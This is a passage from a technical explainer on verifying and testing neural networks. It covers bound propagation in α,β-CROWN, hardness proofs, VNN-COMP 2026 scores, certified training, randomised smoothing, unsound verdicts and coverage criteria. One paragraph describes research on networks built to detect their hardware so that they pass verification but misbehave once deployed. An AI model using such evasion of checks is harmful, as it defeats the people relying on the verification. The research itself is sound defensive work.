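The minimum over the ball is −1.1 with α = 0, −0.65 with α = 1, and −0.6 with α = 0.5, which is the best possible. The original CROWN uses only α = 0 or α = 1. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure used to train networks, and improves the limits on the hidden neurons and the output together.

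The β handles splits. Consider the case at ε = 0.55 where the first neuron is off and the second is on, so that f = x2 − x1. Over the whole ball this can be as low as −1.1, at (1.05, −0.05). But x1 + x2 is 1 there, so the first neuron is on and the point doesn't belong to this case. Plain bound propagation works with the whole ball and has no way to exclude it. A linear-programming solver could, but it would be slow. The alternative is to use the fact that x1 + x2 is at most 0 in this case, so adding any non-negative multiple of it can only lower the value:

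f ≥ x2 − x1 + β·(x1 + x2)

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 2·x2, which is at least −0.1, the true minimum for this case. The tool also tunes β by gradient ascent, so each split adds one more number to optimise, and the calculation stays on the graphics processor. The lower bound remains negative because this ball's radius is larger than the safe radius.

The tool also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that hold for every real input but rule out some of the impossible values the relaxation allows. At ε = 0.4, for example, both inputs are at least 0.1, so h2 can't exceed x1 − 0.1. With this constraint, f is at least x1 + x2 − (x1 − 0.1) = x2 + 0.1, and therefore at least 0.2, which is the exact minimum, found without splitting. Useful cuts are much harder to find in a large network, but a good one can eliminate many branches at once.

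For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, along with the limits l and u it has already calculated. Tight limits make the relaxation more accurate and can show that a neuron is stable, in which case it needs no integer variable. A 2025 addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes parts of a subproblem that are already settled and tightens the limits on the rest. In one application, which checked networks meant to certify that a control system is stable, it reduced both the size of the problem and the running time by over 50%, according to its developers.

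### Why exact verification is hard

These methods still take exponential time in the worst case. There is good reason to expect that no exact method can avoid this, because a fast exact verifier could also quickly solve 3-SAT, the standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

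To turn a formula into a network, represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes

1 − max(0, b − a − c)

which is 0 if b is true and the other two are false, and 1 for every other choice of true and false. Adding these terms up counts the true clauses. But the inputs can also be fractions, and setting every variable to 0.5 gives every clause a full score. To prevent this, add the following term for each variable x:

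max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

It reaches 1 only when x is 0 or 1. With m clauses and n variables, the network's output can reach m + n if and only if the formula has a solution, so proving that the output always stays below m + n is the same as proving that the formula has no solution. The network needs only one hidden layer, with m + 2n neurons.

Katz and colleagues gave a reduction along these lines in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and simple specifications. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output on every input region that contains an open set, including every perturbation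 ball of positive radius.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. A violation is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete, and no known proof method always produces short proofs.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks built to encode formulas. It also rules out a fast algorithm only if P differs from NP, which remains unproven. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's maximum output to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. So if P differs from NP, no fast bounding method can guarantee bounds within, say, a factor of ten of the true value on every network.

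### Do few inputs help?

A network with few inputs is somewhat easier to verify. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries in d dimensions create at most about n^d regions. The small network's two boundaries cut the plane into four regions. Later layers subdivide the regions further, so a network with k hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(kd) regions. The network is linear on each region, so a verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program for each. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound is about 10^51 regions. That is far fewer than the 2^300 (about 10^90) on-off combinations, but still too many to list.

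One would like an algorithm where d affects only a separate factor, so that the running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese, Grillo and Skutella found one for a related question, whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it never sends two inputs to the same values. Theirs takes about (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial in the size. (The hidden layer of the small network isn't injective, since it sends both (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) to zeros.)

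For verification, the later paper by Froese and colleagues gives strong evidence that no such algorithm exists, even with one hidden layer. They start from the problem of deciding whether, in a graph whose nodes have k colours, one can choose a node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are connected. This problem is hard for the complexity class W[1], and no fixed-parameter algorithm for it is known.

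The network has one input per colour, and the value of an input selects a node. Some neurons form narrow spikes that add 1 to the output when an input exactly matches a node's number. Others add 1 when the sum of two inputs matches the sum for a connected pair. The nodes' numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. If the graph contains the required group, the output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise, it stays at least 1 below that. Because the network has only k inputs, a fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would also solve the graph problem.

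With more hidden layers, the problem becomes hard for higher classes in the same hierarchy. If the number of layers is unlimited, verifying even a network with a single input is NP-hard.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some verification papers also give lower bounds on the running time of any exact algorithm. These results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm that takes about 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to constants in the exponent, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation within days. Both refutations have computer-checked proofs.

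The effect on verification depends on what each result assumed:

| Result | Needed ETH? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a violation is NP-hard | No | Stands |
| Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d | No | Stands |
| Verification can't be solved in f(d)·N^o(d) steps, for a network of size N and any function f | Yes | No longer established |
| Injectivity of a layer with m neurons and d inputs can't be decided in 2^o(m + d) steps | Yes | No longer established |

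The refutation removes the support for claims that simple exhaustive algorithms are close to optimal. Froese and colleagues had concluded that listing all the regions is essentially the best anyone can do for verification, and Froese, Grillo and Skutella had concluded the same about trying all 2^m on-off patterns for injectivity. Both conclusions may still be true, but they now need a different argument. As Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, and the refutation itself provides no faster verifier.

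W[1]-hardness rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm only if some problem in W[1] has none. The refutation of ETH also removes one reason for believing this, since ETH implied it. The belief is still standard, and the refutation doesn't contradict it.

The new algorithm probably won't speed up verification even in theory. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Translating a network's arithmetic would presumably also create too many, since each multiplication needs many true-or-false variables for its binary digits.

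In practice the algorithm doesn't help with 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm's fastest version is exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique NeuralSAT already uses to verify neural networks.

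## How far proofs reach and how far they can be trusted

Worst-case results reveal little about the networks people train and use. The best evidence about those networks comes from VNN-COMP, an annual verification contest. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks. Each instance has one network, one property and a time limit, usually between 20 seconds and 20 minutes.

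### What the tools settled

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time. A wrong answer costs 150 points, so it cancels out 15 right ones. The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool on it scores 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. These are the top four tools, plus a simple one for comparison:

| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Share settled | Incorrect |
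|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN, first with fixed slopes and then with tuned ones. It never splits a problem into cases. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs.

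More than half of the instances that SuperSimple settled come from one benchmark, safeNLP, which contains 1,080 properties of small sentence classifiers. Excluding safeNLP lowers the share of instances settled from 46% to 32% for SuperSimple, but only from 94% to 91% for α,β-CROWN.

The people who propose benchmarks choose networks and properties that they expect some tool to handle, and several remove the easiest cases, so the 94% can't be read as the share of questions an engineer might ask that α,β-CROWN could settle. Progress from year to year is hard to measure because the benchmarks change. The regular track had only 16 benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

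### Why the number of parameters misleads

The networks in the contest have between 100 and 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
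| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

How far a proof can reach depends largely on how many neurons are unstable over the inputs in question. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which can push few neurons across zero, but others allow every pixel to change. In the small network, both weighted sums stay positive throughout the ball of radius 0.05 around (0.5, 0.1), so f is exactly 2·x2 there and needs no approximation. In the ball of radius 0.55 around (0.5, 0.5), both neurons are unstable.

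The vision transformers are harder to verify partly because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound curved functions as well as the corner of the ReLU. The benchmark is also hard by design, because it excludes every picture for which a simple CROWN-like method found a proof or PGD with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample.

It is even possible to make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose the sum z of a neuron always lies between 1 and 2, so that the neuron is stable. Then

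z = 1.5 + max(0, z − 1.5) − max(0, 1.5 − z)

holds exactly, but the right-hand side contains two unstable neurons. A tool called ReluSplitter uses this kind of rewriting to produce harder versions of old problems. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120 instances in its benchmark, but PyRAT settled only 94.

Conversely, a network can grow without limit and stay easy in principle. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, start some of their networks with a layer that computes, for each input x,

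t + max(0, a − x) + max(0, x − b)

This equals t whenever x is between a and b. If the whole perturbation ball lies within those limits, the rest of the network receives the same values for every input in the ball, so its output can't change, however many layers it has.

At the other extreme, the drone controller benchmark has only 275 parameters, but just two tools, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, proved any of its 68 true properties. These properties cover large regions of the drone's possible states instead of small balls. The 3-SAT benchmark uses an encoding similar to the one in the hardness proof above, with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled every instance, so NP-hardness seems to have little practical effect at that size, at least for random formulas.

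### A verifier written mostly by an AI model

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University entered vibecheck, which came second. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI model writes the code from plain-language instructions and people read little of it.

The vibecheck tool combines known methods, including bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and tuned slopes. Its developers describe its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new". Vibecheck came within 56 instances of α,β-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. Bak's group also entered its older verifier, nnenum, which settled 1,378 instances and gave 58 incorrect results. The comparison is a little unfair because nnenum doesn't use a graphics processor.

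People usually trust a verifier partly because its developers understand the code. That reason is weaker for vibecheck, so trust in it depends more on testing. It had no incorrect results in the contest, which is good evidence of quality, but the contest can't detect every false proof.

### Certified training and its price

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight, so certified training puts the bounds into the loss. The simplest version represents the perturbation ball around each training image as intervals and propagates them through the network. This gives a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other class's score. Training then calculates the loss as if the network had produced all of these scores for a single input.

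For the small network at ε = 0.3, the lowest score for A is 0.4 and the highest score for B is 0.6. The loss is therefore high, even though the network is right everywhere in the ball. One change that would reduce it is to halve the weights of the second neuron:

h2 = max(0, 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2)

The highest score for B is then 0.3, and interval bounds prove that the class is A. The largest radius they can prove rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The safe radius is still 0.5, so this change makes the network easier to verify but no more robust. It also changes the class at (0.7, −0.1) from B to A, which makes the network less accurate if B was correct.

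Interval bounds overestimate the worst loss in the ball, so training on them alone restricts a network more than necessary. An attack underestimates it. MTL-IBP, a method by De Palma and colleagues (2024), takes a weighted average of the two:

(1 − λ) · (loss under attack) + λ · (loss from interval bounds)

Raising λ makes the network easier to verify, usually at the cost of accuracy. Kaulen trained six classifiers with this method, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Four of the six used CIFAR-10:

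| ε | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified plus timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 8/255, these networks give up much of their accuracy on ordinary pictures. They misclassify more than 40%, whereas the most robust adversarially trained model misclassifies only about 6%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the two remaining networks achieved about 41% and 42% accuracy without an attack, and 28% certified accuracy at a radius of only 1/255.

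Verification can still take a long time after certified training. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 pictures, and those runs took almost 35 days in total. Kaulen chose 60 of the 60,000 tasks for the contest, deliberately including a large share of slow ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its answer can't change within an L2 (straight-line) distance of

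R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and p is the probability that the original network outputs its most frequent class on a noisy copy of the input. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes. If the input is k standard deviations from that boundary, the probability of its class is Φ(k). Moving the input kσ straight towards the boundary reduces this probability to one half. For the same starting probability, a boundary of any other shape allows the input to move at least as far before the probability falls to one half.

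For the small network at (0.5, 0.5) with σ = 0.5, a noisy copy gets class B if its x2 is negative and its x1 is larger than its x2. This happens with a probability of 0.146, so p = 0.854 and

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.854) ≈ 0.5 × 1.053 ≈ 0.527

The small network itself changes class at a distance of 0.5. At (0.5, −0.02), which is 0.52 away, it gives B, while the smoothed classifier provably gives A. The certificate therefore covers only the smoothed classifier and does not protect anyone who deploys the original network.

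For a real network, nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. Suppose 854 of 1,000 noisy copies give class A. We can then say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least about 0.815, which reduces the certified radius to 0.45. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate for that input. A valid certificate covers every point within the radius, including points an attacker picks. The earlier claim from 300 random points was much weaker because it allowed a small part of the ball to be in class B.

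In practice the smoothed classifier needs samples even to classify a picture, so it can give a wrong answer by bad luck or decline to answer. Cohen and colleagues ran the network about 100,000 times to certify each picture. More samples raise the maximum radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, R is only about 3.8σ, and raising σ makes the pictures harder to recognise.

The method has the advantage of working for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a generative model to remove the noise before classifying.

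An L2 radius of 0.5 lets one colour value change by half of its full range. But if all 150,528 values in a picture change equally, each can change by only 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of a brightness step. So these figures cannot be compared with robust accuracy at an L∞ radius of 4/255.

### Why certified accuracy is so far below robust accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best adversarially trained networks have a robust accuracy of about 74%, but the best certified accuracy in Kaulen's table is 35%. Weak proofs, weak attacks and differences in training could all contribute to this gap.

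Weak proofs explain almost none of the standard-width network's low verified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Only the inputs on which the verifier timed out are uncertain, so the true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. A perfect verifier would add at most 1.34 percentage points to the verified accuracy.

Weak attacks probably explain little of the gap either. If they explained all of it, the true robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks would be about half of what AutoAttack measures. The contest provides a check on smaller networks. On four image-classifier benchmarks, SuperSimple's basic PGD attack found 205 counterexamples, while the best tools for each benchmark found a combined 210. Another 112 instances in these benchmarks remained unresolved and could also have counterexamples.

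Attacks do much worse when a network has no useful gradient. The traffic-sign classifiers in the contest lack one because they round their weights or activations to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples for them, vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. Ordinary adversarially trained networks do have useful gradients.

That leaves training as the main cause, including the data and the size of the network. The adversarially trained record holder was a much larger network and had far more training pictures. Adversarial training also only has to make attacks fail, whereas certified training has to keep the bounds tight as well. The record holder is probably quite robust, but no current verifier could prove much about it at 8/255, while the certified network has a small amount of proven robustness. For a safety argument, the choice between them depends on whether an unknown failure is worse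 than frequent known ones. A classifier that is wrong on 43% of ordinary pictures would be useless in many applications, even with a proof.

### Wrong verdicts

All these figures depend on the verifiers' results being correct. Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples, so the contest accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

This rule can reward claims that aren't proofs. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation. If none of them violates the property, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest credited SobolBox with nine proofs on a benchmark of image generators, where no other tool got more than eight. It also gave SobolBox two penalties on that benchmark.

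A more important case is ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT's result could be a real advance, but the benchmark contains few or no false properties, so it might not expose a tool that always answered "proved". In another of the contest's benchmarks, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight false properties. There is little reason to trust its 200 reported proofs until someone confirms them independently.

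In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that the contest version of Marabou was unsound on the same benchmark. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no solution existed when there should have been a counterexample. Several leading tools still use Gurobi for some problems, so their results on those problems depend on Gurobi being correct.

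In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result. Incorrect results include violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 incorrect results, and its developer says that a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, all in two benchmarks, and would have finished third instead of fourth without the penalties.

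### Testing the verifiers

One way to catch false proofs is to test tools on properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains 60 properties, many of them false but with counterexamples that attacks struggle to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7 and SuperSimple none. The winner's only incorrect result in the regular track was on this benchmark, where NeuralSAT had eight. A tool with a weak attack can still perform safely on SoundnessBench if it reports "unknown" rather than "proved" when it misses a counterexample.

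Troxell and colleagues do the reverse and build properties that they know to be true. In one construction, two neurons receive the same sum s with different constants, and the output includes

max(0, s + 0.2) − max(0, s)

The first term is always at least as large as the second, so their difference is never negative. But if s runs from −1 to 1, for example, and a verifier bounds the two terms separately, it gets a lower bound of −1. With many such pairs, the errors add up, and a property that takes one line to prove on paper becomes hard for the verifier to prove. In another construction, Troxell and colleagues calculate the exact safe radius with a mixed-integer solver and choose an ε just below it.

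Tests of five leading verifiers on such problems revealed several concerns about numerical tolerances and a bug in one tool. True properties can expose false counterexamples and missed proofs but not unsound proofs, because a tool that always answered "proved" would be right on every one. A good test suite therefore needs both true and false properties, and the 3-SAT benchmark has 50 of each.

Tolerances also caused problems for the contest, because earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. For example, the small network assigns class A to every point in the ball at ε = 0.5, but it assigns class B to (0.5, −0.0001), which lies just outside. Under a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool that reported this point as a counterexample and a tool that proved robustness could both count as correct.

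Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with fixed software and check the output. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't count against a tool that claimed a proof. This is a sensible compromise, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

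### Proofs that another program can check

A more reliable solution is for verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The small network at ε = 0.4 again needs only one split, on the sign of x1 − x2. For each case, the proof has to show that the conditions for a violation contradict each other:

- **The second neuron is on.** A violation would need 2·x2 < 0, but x2 is at least 0.1. Adding twice the second condition to the first gives 0.2 < 0, which is false.
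- **The second neuron is off.** A violation would need x1 + x2 < 0, but both inputs are at least 0.1. Adding the three conditions together gives 0.2 < 0 again.

The proof consists of the splits and the multipliers for each condition. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. Finding the right splits may take hours, but checking the proof takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do exactly with fractions.

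Marabou can produce proofs of this kind. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for them in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker correct. With such a checker, a bug in the verifier could still stop it from finding a proof, but couldn't make the checker accept a false one. It would also matter much less whether a person or an AI model had written the verifier.

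The NeuralSAT team has also published work on generating and checking proofs. The contest doesn't yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal. One obstacle is proof size, because a branch-and-bound run with millions of cases needs multipliers for every case. Checked proofs are therefore likely to be most practical for small networks such as ACAS Xu.

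### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a checked proof may not apply to the network that runs in a product. Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In exact arithmetic, the small network assigns the input (0.5, −0.000000001) to class B. In 32-bit arithmetic, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both round to 0.5, so f is 0 and the network assigns the input to class A.

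That error is harmless, but rounding can also make a verifier's results wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed a way to search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also showed how to construct networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

The obvious remedy is to round the verifier's bounds outwards so that they always contain the exact result. The PyRAT team claims that its verifier is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but its 2026 description limits this claim to CPUs. That year, the tool ran on a machine with a GPU.

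Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds containing a network's exact result may still not contain the result that the deployed network computes, which depends on the precision and order of its operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A neuron that adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216 outputs 0, but it outputs 1 if it adds the 1 last. Software libraries and graphics processors may use different orders for the same network.

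Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and change their behaviour. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A dishonest supplier could in principle deliver a network that passes verification and misbehaves only on the customer's hardware.

Rounding errors are probably a small danger for networks that nobody has tampered with. They are usually tiny, and an engineer can allow for them by proving that the property holds with a margin. For the small network at ε = 0.49, for instance, f is at least 0.02, and rounding could change it by far less than that. But a margin helps only if somebody has also bounded the rounding error, which can be large in a network with enormous weights that cancel out.

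Engineers introduce larger changes when they compress a network by rounding its weights to fewer bits. Tumlin and colleagues describe a method that treats each weight as a range. On a handwritten-digit classifier, it proved for 69 of 100 pictures that the answer would stay correct if the weights of one layer changed by up to 0.2%, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits. An earlier method proved this for 13. The new method doesn't yet cover the whole-number arithmetic that compressed networks often use.

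A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code for testing such verifiers, from single activation functions to whole networks, each with a known correct verdict. A proof about the code would cover the actual operations in their actual order, but the verifier has to account for the rounding of every addition and multiplication, which is considerably harder than reasoning about real numbers.

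## Testing: coverage, test generation and the missing oracle

A verifier needs a written property and a network that it can analyse in reasonable time. Testing only involves running the network on some inputs and checking the answers, so it works for a network of any size, but untested inputs may still give wrong answers.

### Test suites and coverage

A test suite is a finite set of test cases, usually single inputs but sometimes pairs. The oracle supplies the correct answers. A coverage criterion specifies a set of test objectives, such as making a particular neuron output more than 0. Huang and colleagues define coverage as the share of these objectives that at least one test case meets.

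Neuron coverage is the percentage of hidden neurons whose output exceeds the threshold on at least one test. With a threshold of 0, the reference input (0.5, 0.5) covers only the first neuron of the small network, so neuron coverage is 50%. The test (0.6, 0.4) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.2, so it achieves 100% coverage by itself. It also gives f = 0.8 and the right answer, A. A tester who stops there misses (0.6, −0.05), which activates the same two neurons but gives f = −0.1 and the wrong answer.

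The result also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran small suites of test images through eight networks. With a threshold of 0, the images covered between 68% and 96% of the neurons. With a threshold of 0.75, after each layer's outputs were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the same images covered between 0.2% and 4.3%. There is no obvious reason to prefer one threshold to the other.

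### Stricter criteria

DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, uses the training data as a guide. Testers run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. They can then measure several things:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- **Boundary coverage** counts the neurons that the tests push above or below their recorded range. A ReLU neuron that output 0 somewhere in training can't go below its range, so full coverage may be impossible.
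- **Top-k coverage** counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

Avionics engineers use a different criterion for their most critical software, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Huang and colleagues give the example "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". One test with all three conditions true and another with all three false would exercise every condition both ways, but wouldn't show which of them matters. These four tests do:

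| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | True | False | False |
| 2 | True | False | True | True |
| 3 | False | False | True | False |
| 4 | False | True | True | True |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third, and the decision changes within each pair.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019) adapted this idea in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, treating a neuron as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Their sign-sign criterion needs two inputs for each such pair of neurons. Between these inputs, the first neuron must switch on or off, the rest of its layer must keep its on-off state, and the second neuron must change sign. Three related criteria replace one or both of these switches with a sufficiently large change in value.

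In the small network, the inputs (0.4, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.05) meet the sign-sign objective for h2 and the output. From the first input to the second, h2 switches on, h1 stays on, and f falls from 0.9 to −0.1. Any pair of inputs that meets this objective includes one with a negative f, so a pair inside the ball of radius 0.55 exposes an error. This is an advantage over neuron coverage, but it depends on the second neuron being the output. In a deep network, most neuron pairs lie between hidden layers, where a change of sign need not affect the class.

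Surprise coverage compares the values of a layer's neurons on a test input with their values on the training data. One version uses the straight-line distance between the two sets of values, and another estimates how likely the new values are. The criterion divides the range of scores, up to a chosen limit, into segments and counts the segments that the tests reach. A good suite therefore includes inputs ranging from familiar to strange. If the reference input were the only training example, the input (0.6, −0.05), which the network gets wrong, would have a surprise of 0.79, slightly less than the 0.8 for (0.9, 0.1), which it gets right.

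The small network allows a direct check of whether full coverage forces a tester to find an error. Assume that all tests lie inside the ball of radius 0.55, and that the training inputs filled the square from 0 to 1 for k-multisection coverage:

| Criterion | Must full coverage expose an error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | No | (0.6, 0.4) is enough |
| k-multisection coverage, for any k | No | Inputs with x1 = x2 reach every value of h1, and inputs with x2 = 0 reach every value of h2 |
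| Surprise coverage, up to a distance of 1 | No | Inputs on the line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) reach every distance |
| Sign-sign coverage of h2 and the output | Yes | One input must have a negative f |
| Every on-off pattern | Yes | The class is always B when h1 is off and h2 is on |

The k-multisection criterion fails however narrow the sections are, because it measures each neuron separately, while the error depends on the combination of h1 and h2. Covering every on-off pattern would partly address this. But the pattern that exposes the error fills only about 0.2% of the ball, and Huang points out that a real network can have more than 2^10,000 patterns. Even one test per pattern wouldn't be a proof, since (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.05) have the same pattern but different classes.

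### How tools generate tests

DeepXplore, the tool by Pei and colleagues, searches for coverage and errors together. It starts from an unlabelled input that several networks assign to the same class c. It picks one of the networks, j, and a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and then uses gradient ascent to change the input so as to increase

(sum of the other networks' scores for c) − λ1 · (score of network j for c) + λ2 · (output of neuron n)

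The first two terms push network j towards a different answer while keeping the other networks' answers the same. The last term raises the output of the unused neuron, and the constants λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the terms. The search for an input ends once the networks' answers differ.

Users can restrict the changes to keep the inputs realistic. For photographs, Pei and colleagues limited the tool to making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering part of it with a rectangle, and adding small black patches to imitate dirt on the lens. For Android malware, the tool could only add entries to an app's manifest (the file that lists its permissions and components), so that the app would still work.

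Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore on 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, with a combined 132,057 neurons. Starting from 2,000 inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. Its tests covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random tests.

Pei and colleagues also ran the tool on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term. In three runs, the term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. It also increased the average distance between a generated image and its starting image by 7% to 30%, which they interpret as greater diversity. This is a weak measure of diversity, since brightening every image by the same large amount would also score highly.

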